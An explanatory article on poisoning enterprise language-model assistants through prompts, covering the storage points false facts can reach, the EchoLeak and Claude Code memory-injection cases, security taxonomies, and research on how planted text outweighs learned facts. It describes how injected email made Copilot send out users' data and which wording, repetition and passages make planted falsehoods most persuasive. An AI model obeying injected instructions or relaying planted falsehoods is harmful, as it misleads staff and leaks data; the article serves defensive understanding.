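# Poisoning an enterprise language model's knowledge through prompts

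## What a prompt can change in a company's language model

Prompt-based poisoning means supplying false content to a deployed language model through its inputs so that its later answers are wrong. This is a particular concern for companies because staff and customers tend to treat an assistant's answers as statements from the company. The attacker does not need access to the model's code or training. A typed message, a shared document, or a link that someone else clicks may be enough.

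If a company's travel policy caps hotels at 180 euros a night and someone makes its assistant say 480, an employee might book a room at 450 and lose the difference when finance rejects the claim. Or the finance clerk might check the claim with the same assistant and pay it. Neither has much reason to double-check the figure, since 480 euros is an ordinary price for a room in some cities and the assistant states it as fluently as it would the correct one.

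A language model can draw such a figure from its parametric knowledge, the facts it can state from its trained weights alone. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. The model can also draw the figure from its context, which is all the text it reads before answering. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) describes how a typical company assistant assembles that text using retrieval-augmented generation. A search component looks through the company's files, emails or knowledge base for passages related to the employee's question. The software then combines those passages with the question and a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, and sends the combined text to the model.

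### Outweighed, not erased

An ordinary prompt leaves the weights untouched. The model runs the context through them, produces its answer a few letters or a word at a time, and the weights are the same afterwards as before. In symbols, the model draws its answer from a probability distribution

p(answer | context, weights)

and a prompt can change only the context. Changing the weights takes training. So if a model learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a user tells it that the capital has moved to Sydney, it may well answer "Sydney" for the rest of that conversation (how often models do so varies a good deal with the fact and the wording). The learned fact is still there. In a fresh conversation with the same model and none of the false text, the answer is Canberra again.

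Repair is fairly easy in principle, because deleting the false text restores the old answer without retraining the model. But someone has to find the text first, and it may be in several places.

The Canberra example also makes the model look more reliable than it would be on company facts, which are often missing from its weights. *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024) describes base models as trained on huge public datasets, with some organisations then fine-tuning them, which means further training on a smaller set of their own material. Unless the company published its travel policy or fine-tuned a model on it, the figure of 180 was not in the training data. The data probably did include many other organisations' travel policies, enough to make 180 and 480 about equally believable.

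Researchers use the term parametric certainty for how firmly a model's weights encode a fact, and they often estimate it from how common the subject is in public text. An internal hotel cap scores close to zero by this measure. Fine-tuning would help only somewhat, because the figure might appear in just a few documents, and the weights would still encode 180 after finance raised the cap to 200.

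A context-memory conflict occurs when the context gives one answer and the model's parametric knowledge gives another. The false hotel cap of 480 may not cause much of a conflict of this kind, because the model has little or no parametric knowledge of the cap to outweigh. The false figure competes mainly with the genuine policy document, and only if the search component finds that document. Debar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated complete control over a model's outputs by adversarial means, but falsifying the hotel cap requires much less, only one wrong number in reply to one kind of question.

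### Where a false hotel cap can sit

Besides the weights, the system prompt and the current conversation, a company's assistant usually has a document store of policies, wiki pages and emails that its search component looks through. Many assistants also have persistent memory, which holds notes they save in one session and read in later ones. Some operators reduce computing costs by adding a semantic cache, which stores past questions and answers and returns an old answer when a new question is similar enough. Operators also keep feedback logs of conversations and ratings, which they may later use for training.

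These places differ in who can write to them and in how far a false entry travels.

| Place | Who can write to it | Whose answers it affects | How long a false 480 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer; a company that fine-tunes; others only by way of training data | Everyone who uses that model | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| System prompt | Administrators; any software that copies notes or settings into it | Everyone who uses that assistant | Until an administrator corrects it |
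| Conversation | The employee or customer typing; the author of any file or page they bring in | That person, or everyone in a shared thread | Until the conversation ends or the software drops the older messages |
| Document store | Staff with editing rights; outsiders whose emails or files the search covers | Anyone with access to the document whose question brings it up | Until someone corrects the document and the search index updates |
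| Persistent memory | The user, through ordinary conversation; the author of a link or document that leads the assistant to save a note | Usually that user alone | Until someone deletes the note |
| Semantic cache | Anyone whose question produces an answer that the cache keeps | Everyone who shares the cache and asks something similar | Until the entry expires or an operator clears it |
| Feedback logs | Anyone who chats with the assistant or rates its answers | Nobody, until the operator trains on the logs | As long as the operator keeps the logs; after training, as long as the weights |

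The semantic cache differs from the others because the model does not run when the cache supplies the answer. Neither a firmly learned fact nor a correct policy document protects against a wrong cached answer, because the system consults neither. If one employee asks about hotel limits and gets the wrong answer, 480, for whatever reason, the next forty who ask may get the same answer.

Even outsiders can add text to a company's document store if it includes employees' email. Balashov and colleagues describe the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches its user's email and files. An outsider sent an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions, and when Copilot read it, it sent data from the recipient's files to an external server. EchoLeak stole data, but an email can introduce a false hotel cap just as easily. A well-built search component retrieves only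 what the person asking is allowed to read, so a false cap in one inbox misleads only that employee. An attacker would have to put it on a shared page to mislead the whole staff.

Text can also move from one row of the table to another. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It was written by one of the leads of OWASP's work on memory attacks, who found the flaw with colleagues at Cisco. Hostile text from a downloaded project reached the assistant's persistent memory, and the software placed user memories in the system prompt. Anthropic has since stopped putting memories there. An administrator who had checked every line of the official system prompt would have missed the problem,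 because the hostile text was added from memory.

Of the places listed in the table, only the feedback logs provide a way for a prompt to affect the model's weights. Debar and colleagues complained that outsiders could learn little about which conversations developers use to update their models.

### False facts and injected instructions

Most writing on the security of language models concerns instruction injection, which means slipping a command into text that a model reads, as EchoLeak did. An attacker can also poison a hotel cap without a command, through a wiki page that falsely gives the limit as 480 euros. Such a page contains no odd formatting and no attempt to override anything.

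The difference matters because the standard remedy for injected commands does little about false facts. As Balashov and colleagues explain, a model cannot tell which parts of its input are the user's instructions and which are reference material unless the prompt marks them off. Developers therefore mark them off and instruct the model to treat retrieved text as data. If this works perfectly, the model ignores a command buried in the wiki page but still reports 480, because its developers built it to take figures from retrieved text.

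Security catalogues recognise both kinds of content. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US research organisation MITRE, covers documents placed where an assistant's tools will pick them up, whether they contain hidden instructions or "false or misleading information". Microsoft (2026) defines memory poisoning as an outsider's injection of unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory. In the cases that Microsoft's researchers collected, a command to remember something was followed by the thing to remember, which was sometimes a whole paragraph of a company's marketing copy. The command has to work only once, because the saved claim can mislead the assistant from then on. Anyone who inspects the memory for suspicious commands may find only a plausible sentence about a supplier.

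Other definitions are too broad to preserve the distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes prompt injection as any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Read literally, that includes input from an employee who misremembers the cap and gives the model the wrong figure. The definition is therefore little help to someone who must decide what to filter.

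### Whether to call it poisoning

Some researchers reserve the word "poisoning" for attacks on training. Debar and colleagues classify attacks by their effect on the model. Attacks during training cause permanent poisoning because the corrupt data help form the weights. Attacks at inference time, when the model is answering questions, temporarily affect the output during a user's session but don't change the model. Under this definition, an employee who types a false cap into a conversation has not poisoned the model.

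A decent reason to be this strict about the word "poisoning" is that the two problems need different repairs. A company with a poisoned model must retrain or replace it, and may struggle to tell that anything is wrong. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* warns that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in training, can leave a model acting normally until a trigger appears. A person can read and delete a false note in a memory file. If both problems are called poisoning, managers may discard a sound model when they only needed to edit the wiki.

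In their strict usage, "permanent" and "ephemeral" don't cover most of the table above. A false cap in the document store doesn't change the weights, but it can mislead people for months after the person who planted it has logged off. For the OWASP lead behind the memory essay, the central issue is that the corrupt text persists and the system keeps trusting and reusing it. Debar and colleagues themselves make the distinction less clear by adding that a prompting attack becomes permanent if the developer trains on the conversation.

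OWASP's 2025 entry is also inconsistent on this point. It defines data poisoning as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data. Embedding converts text into lists of numbers that a search component can use to find passages of similar meaning, so the definition already covers more than the model's weights. The entry then justifies the term by referring to tampering with training data, but one of its example scenarios is an attacker who inserts misleading data by prompt injection.

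Security catalogues now mostly use "poisoning" in the broad sense. This does little harm as long as people specify what is poisoned, since poisoned memory and poisoned weights need quite different repairs.

### How MITRE, OWASP and NIST classify it

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue sorts attacks by technique. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers manipulating the context behind the answers or actions of an AI agent, a model that can use tools as well as write text. The entry has one branch for memory and another, "Thread", for earlier messages in the same conversation. *Memory* describes the store as specific to one user and controlled through ordinary conversation, which is also how an attacker's text gets in. A false hotel cap would count as Thread in a conversation, Memory in a saved note and Tool Data Poisoning in a planted document. None of these definitions fits a semantic cache, where the false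 answer bypasses the context.

The hotel cap example falls under several entries across two OWASP lists. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications in August. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the changes by the security vendor Invicti, that list covers the model as a component of an application, while a separate list covers agents. Prompt injection remains first and now includes text that persists in memory. Data and model poisoning is fifth, and misinformation is seventh. Vector and embedding weaknesses, the category to which SC Media assigns poisoned retrieval results, are ninth. The list for agents has its own entry for memory and context poisoning.

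For this edition, OWASP checked its members' vote against 7,714 recorded incidents. Invicti reports that, on the incident record alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten and misinformation would have ranked near the top. OWASP's explanation is that companies defend hard against prompt injection, so fewer clear cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but some planted falsehoods may also be recorded simply as misinformation because nobody traces the wrong answer back to the text that caused it.

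The US standards institute, NIST, stays closer to the strict usage. Its taxonomy, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025), classifies attacks partly by when they occur in a system's life. According to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, NIST lists poisoning and prompt injection as separate attacks on generative AI. NIST would presumably class a false cap typed into a conversation as prompt injection, although MITRE classes the same message as poisoning.

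## How a false statement outweighs a learned fact

A model readily accepts a false hotel cap because its weights hold no competing figure. To test how well a learned fact holds up against a false statement, researchers contradict facts that a model has almost certainly seen many times, such as capital cities. They might tell it that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. The false statement in the context then conflicts with the answer in the weights, Warsaw.

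P(in-context) is the probability that the model gives the answer stated in the prompt, and P(memorised) is the probability that it gives the one it learned. They need not add up to one, since the model can also give a third answer, such as Kraków, or decline to choose. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) built 62,992 such prompts by pairing each of 248 countries with other countries' capitals. Pythia-1.4b, an open research model with 1.4 billion weights, gave the false capital 26% of the time and the true one 43%.

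Many studies compress the two into a memorisation ratio. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, define it as

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. The Pythia figures work out at 43 / (43 + 26), or about 0.62. The ratio ignores every answer that is neither of the two. A low value is also ambiguous, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, because the model may never have known the original answer.

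### Inside the network

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the values in a list of numbers. After the last layer, the model compares that list with a stored vector for every possible next word and gives closer matches a higher probability. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current position. A head can carry "London" forward from the false sentence and can also retrieve what the model has stored about Poland.

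Since the heads' outputs add up, researchers can calculate how far each one pushes the answer towards London or Warsaw. If h is what a head adds to the list, and u is the stored vector for a word, the push is

h · u(London) − h · u(Warsaw)

A positive number favours the context and a negative one favours memory. Yu and colleagues used this calculation to find "in-context heads" and "memory heads". They then reversed and weakened the signal from one memory head among the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b. This raised P(in-context) from 26% to 86.2% and lowered P(memorised) from 43% to 4%.

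Getting the model to favour the memorised fact was much harder. Strengthening the same head raised P(memorised) only to 50%, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to protect true facts this way. The researchers suspected that adjusting attention would not fully solve the problem, because the feed-forward blocks in each layer appear to store many of the facts.

The memory head mostly promoted geographical words and did not act as a general truth switch. When the team applied the same adjustment to facts about companies, products and people, the model produced fewer true answers, fewer false answers and more invalid ones.

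Heads can also switch roles when the false claim comes in a different form. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested Gemma-2b, a small Google model, with a single sentence stating a false capital and with a fluent paragraph supporting the same claim. In the single-sentence prompts, they identified the four heads whose removal most raised the false capital's probability. Removing any one of them raised it by between 0.11 and 0.18, so these heads had been helping the true answer. In the paragraph prompts, removing two of those four lowered the false capital's probability, by 0.17 and 0.13, which means that these two were now helping the false answer.

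Removing several heads at once doesn't reliably help either. With the paragraph in the prompt, the true capital had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most useful head raised that to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues explain that each head responds to the output of earlier layers, so changing one head changes what later ones do. Their method runs the model twice, recording the outputs of a few dependable heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. It can strengthen either the true or the false answer, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet usually lacks.

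Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, asked at what depth the two answers become distinguishable. After each layer they converted the running list into word probabilities as if that layer were the last, and calculated

gap = log P(in-context) − log P(memorised)

averaged over 500 prompts per condition. In every model family they tested, the gap opened decisively only in the second half of the network. This doesn't prove that the model settles the matter there. Earlier layers may already carry the difference in a form that this conversion can't read.

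### One false sentence, five commercial models

The models in those experiments are small and mostly old. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five much closer to what a company would use: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. He took 450 questions from PopQA, a public set of factual questions, many of them about who directed or wrote something. He sorted them into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a stand-in for parametric certainty. For each question he wrote one confident false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film.

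The study used 9,970 calls to the models. In 2,250 of them, the model saw only the question, and in another 2,250, the false sentence came before the question. In a further 2,250, a single message included a reminder of the model's previous answer. In 2,220, the model's own answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation, followed by the false sentence. The last 1,000 calls used 100 of the questions and included an instruction about which source to use.

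| Model | Correct with no false sentence | Gave the false answer after one false sentence | Gave it after first stating its own answer | Gave it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
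| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

One false sentence can displace facts a model already knows, at least in the commercial models whose weights are not public. The study reports separate results for the questions that each model had answered correctly on its own. In the single-message version, which included a reminder of the model's own correct answer, GPT-5.5 still gave the false one 98.2% of the time, Gemini 96.2%, Claude 93.2% and Llama 56.6%. The rates near 99% are weaker evidence of displacement because the models knew only about half the answers to begin with, and where a model had no correct answer, the false sentence displaced nothing.

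Once a model had stated its own answer in an earlier turn, it was less likely to give the false answer about famous subjects than about obscure ones. Claude gave the false answer for 95.3% of the obscure subjects and 71.7% of the famous ones. The rates were 94.6% and 71.0% for GPT-5.5, and 84.6% and 53.8% for Llama. Gemini's rates barely differed. Across the five models, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of a false answer by 31% to 40%, although Gemini's result disappeared under some ways of counting evasive replies. A company's private facts are at least as obscure as the obscure subjects, so the figures of around 95% are the relevant ones for them.

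Jeripity Venkata also tried a second measure of parametric certainty, how often editors had revised the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Frequent revision might mean that the training text contained conflicting versions of the fact. The number of revisions made no detectable difference, but it included edits unrelated to the fact in question.

GPT-5.5 fell from 98.2% with the single-message reminder to 84.0% with the real earlier turn, which he attributes to conversation structure alone. His prompts don't quite support that, because the version with an earlier turn also included a notice that a new source disagreed, and the single-message version did not. That notice alone could have made the models more careful. The test also covers only one round of disagreement, not sustained pressure over many turns.

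Telling the model which source to use had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they gave it between 6% and 71% of the time. Gemini had seemed unable to resist a false sentence at all, but evidently could when told to. DeepSeek gave the false answer more often under this instruction than in the earlier test, where it had first stated its own answer, although a quarter of its replies in that test gave neither answer.

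The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and nobody seems to have checked it closely. Its discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts, but its results give that figure for obscure facts and 71.0% for famous ones. Its reference list credits Longpre's paper to nine people instead of six. It scored answers by matching strings of letters, which can miss short surnames. These problems don't cast doubt on a gap as wide as 98% against 6%, but I would not rely on differences of a few points between models. A company whose assistant runs on a newer model needs to measure that model, because the five in the study differed widely.

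### Size, fame and wording

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capital-city experiment on 31 openly available models of up to 32 billion weights, and added facts about athletes, books, companies and languages. The models came from the Pythia and GPT-2 families and from two newer ones, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. They gave every model the same plain text, without the formatting that chat assistants normally receive, so the results may not apply exactly to finished products.

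Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, partly because they know more. The rank correlation between size and P(memorised) was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model exceeded every smaller one. The smaller Pythia models, for instance, could not name any book's author even without a false sentence, so their near-zero P(memorised) on authors is not evidence of how they treat a fact they know.

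Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also changed P(memorised), but not in a consistent direction. In Qwen3, it lowered P(memorised) by an average of 12.7 percentage points. In Ministral-3, P(memorised) rose by 20.9 points in the version trained to follow instructions and fell by 5 points in the version trained to reason.

Yu and colleagues reported that models are more likely to give the true capital over a false one in the prompt when the country appears often in training text. In the replication, this effect was clear in 17 of the 31 models but absent in the two largest Qwen3 models. Those two may have been trained on so much text that even obscure capitals are firmly encoded, or the replication's frequency estimates, which came from general word counts, may not match Qwen3's training text. Yu and colleagues also found that models were less likely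 to repeat a false capital if it was well known. For example, they were less likely to repeat Beijing than Palikir, the little-known capital of Micronesia.

Supporting the false claim with a fluent passage of roughly a hundred words raised P(in-context) in all 31 models. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 points, with a median of 19. Qwen3-Base-8B went from giving the false answer 39% of the time to 97%. Longer text alone did not reliably have this effect. An unrelated passage about plant cells, placed between the false sentence and the question, raised P(in-context) from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8b but lowered it by as much as 38.8 points in one Ministral-3 model.

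Repeating the false statement was simpler and nearly as effective. In the Pythia models, stating the false capital twice brought P(in-context) to between 85% and 97%. Even when the prompt said that a city was *not* the capital, the smallest Pythia model preferred that city to the true capital 97% of the time. The largest did so only 9% of the time, rising to 26% when unrelated prose separated the denial from the question. These models are weak by current standards, but the result is a reason to be careful with correction notices that repeat the wrong figure.

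The wording of the question had the largest effect. It is up to 80 percentage points in the abstract and up to 95 in the body of the paper, and the two numbers seem to come from different tests. The 95 is a change in P(memorised) for Qwen3-14B across five wordings. The model never preferred the true capital in a question-and-answer format, but preferred it 95% of the time when completing a sentence that began "Of course". The 80 matches an appendix test that measured P(in-context) on the Pythia models. The abstract's claim concerns reliance on memorised knowledge, so 95 is the better figure for it.

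That result is also a reason for caution about the other numbers, because a rate measured with one prompt format describes the model only with that format. An assistant that rejects a false statement when an auditor asks about it one way may accept it when an employee asks another way.

### Why earlier studies seemed to disagree

Longpre and colleagues are often cited as showing that models ignore what they read. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is cited as showing that they adopt it. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time in the first study and adopted the document's answer about 96% of the time in the second.

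Jeripity Venkata argues that the two teams got conflicting results because their false documents differed in coherence. Longpre and colleagues took passages that a model had already used to answer a question correctly and replaced the answer with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. The model still answered "Germany", and the rest of the passage still fit that answer. Xie and colleagues instead gave models fluent passages written from start to finish to support the false answer.

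He acknowledges that he did not test the idea. The 31-model replication comes closer to testing it, since adding a coherent passage moved every model towards the false answer. But such a passage may also repeat the claim or add reasons to believe it, and repetition alone had a large effect on Pythia. Coherence is probably only part of the explanation.

The models were very different. Longpre and colleagues ran their main tests on T5, an older Google model that they had trained further on question-answering data. Versions trained on Natural Questions, a collection of ordinary search queries, went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time, compared with up to 75% for versions trained on questions about news articles. The passages were altered in the same way in both cases, so incoherence alone cannot explain the gap. The models also kept the original answer most often on questions that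 were the same as or similar to those they had seen in training.

When the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the model almost stopped relying on the old answers. This suggests that training can create or remove that reliance. Makers of current assistants have a strong reason to remove it, since a model that ignores retrieved documents is of little use to a company. But the same training makes the assistant more vulnerable to false documents.

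Real assistants usually retrieve several passages at once. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found that 2% to 15% of answers still came from the model's memory even when every passage contained the false answer. When only some passages did, the models leaned towards the original answer. Planting one page is therefore less likely to work if the assistant also retrieves genuine pages on the same subject. The model's memory supports those pages when the fact is well known, but a hotel cap may appear on only one genuine page, with no support from memory.

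### When the task calls for the model's own knowledge

In most of these experiments, researchers ask the model a question that the document is supposed to answer. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the facts the same and changed the task. To find out what each model had learned, they asked each question in several ways and kept only the consistent answers. They then gave the model passages that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party.

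Contradictory passages lowered scores sharply when the task called for the model's own knowledge, but made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, instructed each time to use its own knowledge, scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. A false hotel cap of 480 euros is an example of a plausible contradiction.

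GPT-5.5, a later model from the same company, gave the false answer only 6% of the time under a similar instruction, far less than that 33.7%. The test materials may explain much of the difference. Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence, with a name picked at random, and warned that the document might be wrong. Sun and colleagues used full passages from collections of questions that have more than one defensible answer, so some of their "contradictions" were views a sensible reader might adopt. Even so, their passages look more like a document that an employee might find on a company wiki, so I expect an instruction of this kind to protect a real assistant less well than the 6% suggests.

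Learned knowledge also interfered when GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from the passage. It scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned. A company can have the same problem with a real but unusual policy, because the assistant may describe what most companies do instead. Instructions that tell a model to rely on the documents help with this problem but also make planted falsehoods more effective.

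The researchers compared two ways of making a contradictory passage more persuasive. Explaining why the model's belief was wrong made the model rely on the passage more, but repeating the passage until it reached the same length worked at least as well. Repetition also did less damage when the model was supposed to use its own knowledge. When the models made mistakes with repeated text, they tended to choose the answer that appeared most often.

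Sun and colleagues found the same interference in models that grade other models' answers. They had GPT-4o compare answers with a supplied reference on 50 examples that people also graded. Agreement between GPT-4o and the people was 0.79 on a scale that corrects for chance, compared with 0.90 among the people. GPT-4o marked one answer wrong because it gave dangerous medical advice, even though the answer matched the reference.

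### Facts edited into the weights

If context can outweigh a learned fact so easily, a company might want to place its own facts in the weights. Knowledge editing does this by changing a small part of a trained model so that it gives a new answer about one subject. A common method, MEMIT, treats certain layers as a lookup table in which an internal representation of the subject, the key, leads to a representation of the answer, the value. It looks for new weights W′ that minimise

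‖W′K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖W′K₀ − W₀K₀‖²

K₁ holds the keys for the facts to change, and V₁ holds the values that produce the new answers. K₀ holds the keys for the facts that should stay as they are under the old weights W₀, and λ sets how strongly the edit preserves them.

Researchers usually test such edits by prompting the model for the fact with no text before the prompt. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) added a sentence before it. In one of their examples, an edited model should say that Tim Cook works for Amazon, but it answers "Apple" again when the prompt follows a question about who develops the iPhone. They made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer appeared and the old one did not. Edits made with the MEMIT method succeeded 90.9% of the time with no added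 sentence, 72.7% when the sentence contained something closely related to the old answer, and 46.4% when it named the old answer.

Those sentences only had to mention the old answer, not claim that it was still correct. This is a weaker form of interference than the false statements in the capital-city tests. It would also be hard to filter, because a true sentence about the iPhone can cause it. If a company has edited a correction into its model, an old email quoting the former figure could undo the correction without anyone intending harm.

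MEMIT's edits failed more often when the preceding text came from the user. Under a slightly different measure, MEMIT's success rate was 86.5% when related words appeared in the model's own text and 73.9% when the same text appeared as the user's message. Park and colleagues suspect that training models to satisfy users makes them attend more to what users write.

Their own method, CoRE, varies the text in front of each edit and penalises differences in the model's internal state from one text to another. When the preceding sentence named the old answer, CoRE succeeded 55.4% of the time and MEMIT 46.4%. Another method, EMMET, reached 78%, but it altered many facts it should have left alone and ruined the model's performance on general tests.

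## False question-answer pairs presented as examples

Suppose someone pastes a list of questions and answers into a company's assistant. One pair falsely gives the hotel cap as 480 euros, another applies the same cap to a room in Lyon, and a third gives the correct breakfast allowance. The list looks like training data, and it can change the assistant's next answers even though nobody is training the model. This happens through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern or fact from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, will usually supply the French.

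Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from such examples and how much the examples only bring out abilities it already has. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence on both sides. Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and performance did not fall dramatically. False answers in examples would do little harm if this were true of every model, but Wei and colleagues found that larger models do start to learn from switched labels.

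A false hotel cap is an easier case than a switched label, because the model only has to copy the answer from the prompt. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, mention one known mechanism for copying, the "induction head", an attention head that matches a pattern from earlier in the text and copies what followed it. When an employee asks a question that is already in the pasted list, such a head could copy the false answer.

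### A weight change that nobody stores

Dherin and colleagues give a mathematical account of why examples in a prompt can resemble training. In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward block multiplies the output of the attention heads by a matrix of weights, W. Without the examples, the block receives a list of numbers, a. With the examples, it receives a + d, where d is the shift that the examples cause. The block would produce the same output if someone removed the examples and added a matrix U to the weights instead:

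W(a + d) = (W + U)a, where U = W d aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a, and aᵀ is a written as a row instead of a column. The formula works for any nonzero a because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², which makes Ua equal to Wd.

Take W to be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, with a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 2). With the examples in the prompt, the output is (1, 2). The formula gives

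U = [0 0; 2 0] and W + U = [1 0; 2 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying W + U by (1, 0) also gives (1, 2), so the examples had the same effect as writing a 2 into one corner of the matrix.

The model only multiplies the identity matrix by (1, 2) and never calculates or saves U. If someone deletes the examples, d and U both become zero, and the output returns to (1, 0).

U also depends on the word the model is processing. Suppose another word reaches the same block as (2, 0) and the examples don't shift it. The correct output is (2, 0), but the U calculated above would produce (2, 4). Goldwaser and colleagues therefore recalculated the weight change for every word their model wrote. For a toy model, however, Dherin and colleagues found a single fixed change that approximated the effect of the examples, which is a small step towards distilling a prompt into weights.

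They tested the exact formula on a ten-layer model trained to fit linear relationships between numbers. The model's internal values agreed to about a millionth whether it was given the examples or had its weights altered instead. They also trained the model on the same examples in the ordinary way, and its errors fell much as before. Goldwaser and colleagues extended the mathematics to more recent designs and tested it on Google's Gemma 3 and on a Falcon model. In one test, Gemma wrote a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. With recalculated weights and no prompt, it gave almost exactly the same probabilities for each next word. However, the basic formula was unstable in low-precision arithmetic.

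Neither team tested whether a false statement displaces a learned fact. The formula doesn't show whether it does, because it holds for any prompt and any weights. Even in an untrained model, which has random weights and has learned no capital cities, examples in the prompt have an equivalent U. Something other than the formula must explain why a trained model answers "London" in one case and "Warsaw" in another.

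Dherin and colleagues point out that U has the same form, one column multiplied by one row, as the changes some knowledge-editing methods make to stored weights. They take this as a sign that both use the same mechanism. The shared form is weak evidence, because the smallest correction that changes a matrix's output for one input always has that form. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many other weight changes would produce the same output.

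### Editing a fact with worked examples

People also put new facts in prompts for legitimate reasons. A company may need to correct an outdated answer from a rented model whose weights it cannot change. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced in-context knowledge editing for this purpose. The prompt contains the new fact and up to 32 examples about other facts, each with its own new fact, question and answer.

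In a "copy" example, the question uses the same words as the new fact. An "update" example rephrases it. A "retain" example asks about something the new fact doesn't affect and gives the old answer. In one "retain" example, the new fact is that Messi plays tennis, the question is who produced Google, and the answer is still Larry Page. The software picks examples close in meaning to the fact being changed.

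Researchers judge such an edit by three measures, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*:

- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer to the exact question. Asked for the hotel cap, it answers 480 euros.
- **Generality:** the model also applies the new fact to rephrased questions and to questions that depend on it. Asked whether a room at 450 euros is within policy, it says yes.
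- **Specificity:** answers about unrelated facts stay as they were. The meal allowance doesn't change.

An attacker has as much reason as an honest editor to want specificity, because someone would soon notice if the assistant also started giving 480 euros as the meal allowance.

The editing experiments are direct evidence about false facts because the usual test set, CounterFact, consists of them. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true answer with a false one, such as Rome instead of Seattle for the location of the Space Needle. To measure specificity, researchers ask about other subjects with the same true answer, such as other things in Seattle. This test is demanding because those facts are the most likely to change by accident.

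Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. They counted an edit as successful when the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, so a score of 100% does not mean the model would always state the false answer.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2% | 15.9% | 83.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 99.9% | 96.4% | 11.9% |
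| MEND, which changes the weights | 90.4% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| ROME, which changes the weights | 100% | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| New fact alone in the prompt | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| New fact with 32 examples | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% |

The new fact alone reached 99.7% reliability, so the examples could barely improve on that. They did make the model more confident in the false answer, whose average lead over the true answer on rephrased questions grew from 32.9 to 64.5 percentage points. Their largest effect was on specificity, which roughly doubled, meaning that the false fact spread less to neighbouring facts.

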